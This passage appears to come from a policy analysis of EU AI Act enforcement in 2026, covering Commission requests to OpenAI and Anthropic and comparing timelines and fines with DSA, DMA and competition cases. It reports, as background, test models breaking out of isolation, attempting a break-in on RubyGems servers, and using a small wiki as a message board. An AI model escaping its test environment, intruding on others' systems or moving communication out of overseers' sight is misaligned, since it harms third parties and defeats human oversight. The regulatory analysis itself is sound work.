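The researchers' version also leaves it unclear whether the attempted break-in was a serious incident under the Act. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and a failed break-in may lead to none. A successful attack on RubyGems could have spread malicious code to many other programs, but the definition does not cover harm that an incident might have caused.

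The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is somewhat stricter. It gives signatories five days to send an initial report after they learn that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could still argue that the contact with RubyGems was not a breach, or not a serious one. Euractiv says the report is required but that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be.

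If a report was due, the length of the delay depends on when OpenAI learned of its agents' role. By the time the Commission confirmed that it had not received a report, OpenAI had known for one week if it learned from the researchers, or for almost four months if its own staff had noticed in May. OpenAI could hardly call the longer delay reasonable, but it could still dispute that the incident was serious or that the duty applied to the models it was testing.

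The Commission could resolve this by requesting OpenAI's internal records of the incident under Article 91. The records should show when staff first saw the activity, how they classified it and who decided not to report it. A company that carefully considered whether to report an incident and wrongly decided not to has a much better defence against a charge of negligence than one that never considered it.

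Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki in Graz, as a message board. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it to the AI Office, but Cornelißen records that the Commission had confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Cornelißen's version is better supported because it gives a dated confirmation. Regnier also declined to tell journalists when the report had arrived, which implies that it existed.

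Whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a small wiki affects how to judge its silence on RubyGems. Euractiv suggests that the company may read the reporting duty narrowly and report only its worst incidents, since Hugging Face, the one incident it clearly reported, is the most serious known. But if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, a narrow reading would not easily explain why it left out RubyGems. The company may have believed that nothing harmful had happened there, or may not have known about the activity.

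Public pressure seems to have had some effect. Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to describe precisely what the company planned to do. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had acted unexpectedly, and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Current and former employees of AI companies had also voiced concerns in public, so the pressure did not come only from the Commission.

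As far as the public record shows, the Commission did not use any formal power over RubyGems that September. It has not announced a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

### Formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, the Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. A news agency report by dpa-AFX on 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), linked the requests to cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) described them as increased pressure on the two companies.

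Virkkunen spoke to the scientific panel on the same day as the dpa-AFX report and, according to Constantin, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In August, she had described the security questions mainly as being about model theft. A company can protect its model well against thieves and still let the model reach the internet during a test, so the two risks need different questions.

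In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She did not name any companies.

Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. According to Constantin's account of its report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. The Commission has since confirmed that it sent requests to both companies, but Euronews is still the only source for the claim that their documents were insufficient.

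If the explanation is correct, the Commission's preferred method, close dialogue, had produced documents in the two most important cases, but not the ones officials needed. The formal requests exposed both companies to fines for bad answers. They also brought the Commission closer to testing a model on the compliance ground, because documents that a company volunteers do not count as information gathered under Article 91.

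### The replies and the reports of a formal case

In November, the Commission was asking for more detail, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. These may have been new questions or a fuller description of the October requests, which covered some of the same subjects.

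The Commission's question about the number of incidents suggests that it doubted it knew about every case. It had reason to, because outside researchers, not OpenAI, had brought the RubyGems activity to light. A company that left an incident out of its answer would risk a fine for giving incomplete information, whether or not Article 55 had required it to report that incident.

Besides the incidents, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a problem the scientific panel had discussed at its meeting on 9 October.

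Both companies had replied by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter as saying that a case could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In such a case, the Commission would have to defend its view that the Act covers models still in testing.

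It would also differ from a case about the break-ins alone, because the Commission would ask whether each company had foreseen that a model might escape, how likely it had judged an escape to be, and what it had done about the risk. Risk assessments written before the tests would be the most useful evidence. An assessment could prove negligence if it showed that the company had identified the danger and chosen weak isolation anyway. If the company had never considered the danger, its omission from the assessment could be the breach.

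The formal stage starts when the Commission opens proceedings, which it had not done against either company by 6 December. News reports since October that the EU is "investigating" the two companies use the word in its ordinary sense, which includes sending questions.

### The powers still unused

The table shows the public record on 6 December 2026.

| Power | Public record |
|---|---|
| Formal request for information (Article 91) | Used in August and October 2026 |
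| Structured dialogue before a formal step | No announced use |
| Evaluation of a model, or a demand for access (Article 92) | No announced use |
| Request to comply with duties or reduce a risk (Article 93) | No announced use |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | No announced use |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Mentioned as a possibility, no announced use |
| Interim measures (procedural regulation) | No announced use |
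| Proceedings that may end in a fine | Reportedly in preparation |
| Fine (Article 101) | None |

The table is more reliable for major fines than for structured dialogues or access decisions. A large company would probably have to tell its investors about a major fine, but the Commission does not have to announce a structured dialogue or an access decision, so one could be under way without the public knowing. The spokesperson's December statement that the Commission had sent only requests concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence about other providers.

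The AI Office is in frequent contact with providers, but a meeting counts as a structured dialogue only if the Office opens it as one under the Act.

### How signatories and non-signatories fared

The Commission had promised to place more trust in companies that follow the Code of Practice and to ask other companies for more information. The public record does not clearly show that it has favoured signatories or put pressure on other companies.

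Signing the whole Code did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from receiving formal questions about specific incidents, and they are the only companies publicly known to have received them. Google has also signed and disclosed a similar incident in September, but reports of the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing may explain this, since Google disclosed its incident seven weeks after Anthropic did. The Commission may also have questioned Google informally.

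The Commission says it sent its copyright questions to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. These criteria could apply to signatories of the Code as well as to other companies. At least three of the more than 30 recipients had not signed the whole Code, since the April list had only 28 full signatories.

Close dialogue with officials may have mattered more in the August safety requests than being a signatory. Signatories often have such dialogue because they can join the taskforce and send the AI Office their risk documents. But a small signatory may have little contact with officials, and a company that hasn't signed can still talk to them regularly.

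Meta would be the best test of whether the Commission treats non-signatories more strictly. It makes advanced models and has refused to sign, and Borak lists its models among those involved in recent hacking incidents. Euractiv asked Meta, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic in August whether the Commission had contacted them, and none immediately responded. Meta's lack of response is therefore not evidence of how the Commission has treated it.

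### Has the Commission been too cautious?

The Commission presents its approach as firm but gradual. "The AI Act is fully enforced," Regnier said in September, and Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". In its guidance, the Commission calls dialogue the first tool of choice. Its escalation has been consistent with that, moving from voluntary documents to formal requests and perhaps soon to proceedings.

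Critics in the Parliament want the Commission to move faster. Axel Voss, a German member from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), he also considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-changing technology.

A New York Times investigation, summarised in the same newsletter, gives two possible reasons for the Commission's caution. The AI Office is short of staff and money, and von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because they feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. The newspaper also noted that the law was unclear on the Hugging Face incident.

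In an open letter to EU leaders, the research and advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call on the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers tell it, for example about their computing power use and test results. The letter's supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

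Criticism that the Commission has been slow is only partly fair. It has to evaluate a model before it can order mitigation, and a full evaluation would take about seventeen weeks by the estimate in the previous section. Even if the AI Office had started one on 24 August, it would not have finished until 21 December. And if the Commission quickly opened a weak case over models still in testing and lost in court, the ruling would limit its powers over every provider.

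The Commission has a weaker excuse for not having visibly started an evaluation. It can evaluate a model on the systemic-risk ground without sending questions first, and it had known since July that a model could break into another company's servers. By the same estimate, preparing the tests would have taken about six weeks, so the Commission could have demanded access in the first half of September. It could also have avoided the dispute about unreleased models by testing a related model that was already on sale in the EU.

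The letter's point about checking providers' claims is therefore stronger than its call to use every power. Through its formal powers, the Commission has so far gathered only documents and answers from the companies themselves. The threat of a fine makes companies less likely to lie, but it does not help when a company wrongly believes that its test environment is secure. An outside test can find that kind of mistake before the next model escapes.

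## What the Commission's other digital enforcement suggests

The Commission has never finished a case about an AI model, but it has fined technology companies under three other sets of rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest "gatekeeper" companies from favouring their own products or locking in business customers. Competition law is much older than both acts and has produced the largest fines.

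Christoph considers the DSA the closest precedent. The first platforms had to comply with its strictest duties from late August 2023. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a request for information 48 days later and opened proceedings after 115 days. Enforcement of the AI Act has started at a similar pace. The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, but it had opened no proceedings after 126 days.

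### How long the cases took

The table shows five cases that ended in a fine. The DSA dates come from the European Commission's list of enforcement steps, and the dates for Google's DMA case come from the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

| | X | Temu | AliExpress | Google Search and Play | Google Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
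| Law | DSA | DSA | DSA | DMA | Competition |
| First request | 12 Oct 2023 | 28 June 2024 | 6 Nov 2023 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Proceedings opened | 18 Dec 2023 | 31 Oct 2024 | 14 Mar 2024 | 25 Mar 2024 | 15 Apr 2015 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 18 June 2025 | 19 Mar 2025 | 20 Apr 2016 |
| Decision | 5 Dec 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 18 July 2018 |
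| Fine | €120 million | €200 million | €550 million | €890 million | €4.343 billion |
| Days from first request to fine | 785 | 699 | 987 | – | – |
| Days from opening to fine | 718 | 574 | 858 | 850 | 1,190 |

The Commission decided its DMA cases against Apple and Meta faster than its case against Google, which took 28 months. It opened all three on the same day and fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, after about 13 months. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) gives those fines as €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Under the DMA, the Commission should try to decide within 12 months of opening a case.

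In the three DSA cases, the Commission opened proceedings between 67 and 129 days after its first request. News of the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came on 9 October 2026, so opening proceedings in December or January, as Bloomberg expects, would be in line with those cases. If the Commission opened proceedings in mid-December and took as long to impose a fine as it did in the DSA cases, the fine would come between July 2028 and April 2029.

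By the time the Commission issued a fine, the models involved would probably be out of date. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, about 130 days apart. At that rate, a company would release four to six newer models between the opening of a case and the fine. When the Commission first questioned X, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-4. By the day it fined X, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

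The AI Act's short deadline for the provider's reply will not save much time. In the four DSA and DMA cases in the table, between 304 and 511 days passed from the preliminary findings to the decision. The Commission spent most of that time assessing replies, negotiating and drafting.

Appeals take even longer. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in the Android case on 2 July 2026, almost eight years after the Commission imposed the fine, which a lower court had reduced to €4.125 billion.

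### Do fines come too late?

A fine imposed two years after the event cannot stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, and it may not end the breach quickly either. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) notes that X had 60 working days to explain how it would change its paid "blue checkmarks", which the Commission had found deceptive. It had 90 working days to submit a plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted X's action plan on 15 July 2026, 1,007 days after its first request.

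The usual reply is that the Commission's other tools work sooner. Its first request for information to X gave the company six days, until 18 October 2023, to answer some questions and set a second deadline of 31 October, according to *The European Commission sends a request for information to X*.

The best evidence for this reply is the TikTok Lite case. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks first. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then committed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made this commitment binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case.

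A similar promise from an AI provider would deal with the problem of near-identical replacement models. But TikTok gave up little, because its rewards were a new feature in only two countries. An AI company would fight much harder for its best model, especially because the Commission's power to order interim measures under the AI Act has a weaker legal basis.

Google also began changing its search results and its Play Store terms before the DMA decision. The prospect of a fine can therefore change what a company does, even if the fine comes late.

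However, commitments do not always resolve a case quickly. The Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on its advertising archive 655 days after opening that case, on the same day it fined X. It fined Temu only 574 days after opening proceedings. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that Meta settled about 31 months after the Commission opened its case. Commitments do not always replace a fine either. The Commission accepted some from AliExpress in June 2025 and fined the company 13 months later.

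The TikTok Lite case seems to have moved quickly because the Commission threatened an immediate suspension, which it did not do in the cases that settled more slowly. This suggests that the Commission will get quick results on AI models only if providers believe it would actually restrict a model.

A late fine can still be useful when the breach lies in a company's practices. For example, a provider might replace its model four times during a case but keep using the same badly isolated test network.

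### The largest possible fines

The maximum fine for AI model providers is the lowest of the five in the table. The amounts in the third column are for a company with a worldwide turnover of €300 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine, share of worldwide turnover | Maximum for this company | Daily penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | 3% | €9 billion | No usable power |
| Data protection law | 4% | €12 billion | None in the EU regulation |
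| DSA | 6% | €18 billion | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| DMA | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches | €30 billion or €60 billion | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Competition law | 10% | €30 billion | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Actual fines are usually far below these limits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so the €890 million fine was about 0.25% of a year's revenue. The Android fine was an exception, at more than 4% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. The AI Act's limit would have reduced that fine by about a third but would not have affected the other fines on Google or its American competitors in the first table.

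OpenAI will soon face the DSA's higher maximum fine too. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the strictest DSA duties apply four months after a company learns of its designation. These duties cover the risks of ChatGPT as a service, so they would be of little use against an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

### Would the threat of a fine deter a provider?

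The deterrence argument assumes that a provider compares what it gains by breaking the rules with what it expects to lose. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could release a model two months early by cutting its safety tests short.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. If the Commission instead fined it 0.25% of turnover, as it did Google, the fine would be €50 million. Either fine would deter less if it came after a two-year delay.

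The provider then has to estimate its chance of being caught and fined, which nobody knows. It is probably lower than under the DSA, because outsiders can look at a platform's advertising archive but cannot see which tests an AI company skipped. If it were 25%, the expected fine would be €150 million at the maximum and €12.5 million at Google's rate.

Early release can be worth more than that. If the two months bring in an extra €300 million of profit, the provider would expect to gain from releasing early unless it thought its chance of receiving the maximum fine was above 50%. If the fine were €50 million, it would gain even if it was certain to be fined.

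Losing the EU market is a larger threat. If the provider makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing them for three months would cost it about €1 billion in revenue. A 10% chance of this adds at most €100 million to the expected cost. The total is still below €300 million, so a company that cared only about these amounts would release early. If the shortcut saved only a week, worth about €35 million, the risk would not be worth taking.

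On these assumptions, the Commission's powers deter small shortcuts better than large ones, and most of the deterrence comes from the risk of losing access to the EU market.

Google's record also suggests that fines alone do not deter a rich company. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts Google's total EU competition and DMA fines at €10.38 billion, about 3% of one year's revenue. The Commission took "recurrence" into account when it set the latest fines. But this record is one-sided because it leaves out the breaches that a company decided against. Comparing fines with revenue also ignores customers' trust, lawsuits elsewhere and the provider's own wish to avoid a disaster, all of which may matter more to an AI company than an EU fine.

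### Pressure from the United States

The AI providers most likely to face a fine are American, and the US government has repeatedly objected to EU fines on American companies. President Trump threatened new tariffs after the Commission fined Google over its advertising technology in September 2025, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

US pressure on the EU grew in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported on 21 July that members of Congress wanted an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had also warned the EU to stop charging American technology companies. The Commission still fined Google €890 million on 23 July. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate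 EU trade practices*, reported that Trump announced a trade investigation the next day and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

There is no public sign that the EU has reversed any of them. In November, Greer's office published Section 301 findings on 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not fines on technology companies (USTR, 2026).

On 24 September, the US Justice Department said it had also applied to support X's challenge at the EU's General Court to its €120 million fine. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

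US pressure has therefore not stopped the Commission from fining American companies, but it may have affected the timing. In early September 2025, Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up the advertising fine because of tariff talks with Washington. The Commission imposed it a few days later.

It is harder to tell whether the pressure has made fines smaller. Under the DSA, the Commission fined the Chinese-owned platforms AliExpress and Temu more than X, but for different breaches. It has also issued at least four sets of preliminary findings against Meta without a fine. The latest, on scam advertisements, are in its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has received five sets without a fine, so Meta's treatment doesn't show that the Commission is being cautious towards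 an American company. The Commission's stated preference for compliance over punishment explains both cases. LaCasse's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations* quotes the privacy expert Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna making this point about the day the Commission fined X and settled with TikTok.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Commission supervises 28 services under the strictest DSA rules, and far fewer companies make systemic-risk models. Officials can therefore know each company better and may spot a breach sooner. But losing a case would also do more damage, because every other provider would rely on the judgment.

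Proof will usually be harder to obtain for AI models than for platforms. X's blue checkmarks were visible to anyone with an account. In the Temu case, the Commission relied partly on a mystery shopping exercise, in which buyers checked whether toys and small electronics on the site met EU safety rules. The equivalent for a model is an evaluation, and the provider can dispute the test itself. The Commission requested access to some of X's technical interfaces 13 months after opening its case. If it waited that long to demand access to a model, the provider might already have retired the model.

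The DSA cases against Temu and AliExpress are still useful precedents for Article 55, because the Commission preliminarily found in both that the company had assessed its risks badly. It objected that Temu had used general industry information instead of facts about its own marketplace. It could make the same objection to an AI company that did not study its own test network when assessing the risk of a model escaping.

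Competition lawyers can use decades of judgments to predict much of what a court will accept. No court has yet ruled on Article 55, and X's challenge to the first DSA fine is still pending. The first providers to face a fine under the AI Act will therefore have good reason to appeal.

The case most directly related to AI is the Commission's DSA investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, which it opened on 26 January 2026. Users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and argues that platforms should not be able to choose which built-in services to leave out. An AI provider could similarly leave its internal research models out of its risk assessment. The Commission would have weaker grounds to object, because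 it is unclear whether the AI Act covers those models.

The harm from Grok and the launch of TikTok Lite were both public, so the Commission could act within days. The AI incidents of 2026 began in private tests, so officials depended on others to report them.
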